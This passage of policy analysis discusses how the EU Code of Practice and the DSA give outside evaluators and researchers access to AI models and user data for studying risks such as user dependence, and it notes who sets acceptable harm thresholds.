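The Code gives outside evaluators more access and protection than the frameworks do. Signatories must provide free access to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms should work well for risks that show up in a model's answers. But an evaluator who has the model and no information about its users can't learn much more about dependence than the developer can from its own tests.

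The DSA addresses part of this gap. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers will be able to request OpenAI's data to study systemic risks and check whether its safeguards work. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. A researcher studying dependence could ask for the results of any trial of ChatGPT's break reminders, then survey consenting users about their friendships and health.

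Each side could therefore assess the steps for which it has evidence, but someone must still decide how much harm is acceptable. Under the Code, developers decide first, and the AI Office can challenge their decision. Stelling and colleagues found that almost none of the 12 companies had committed to asking the public or outside experts where to set the limit.
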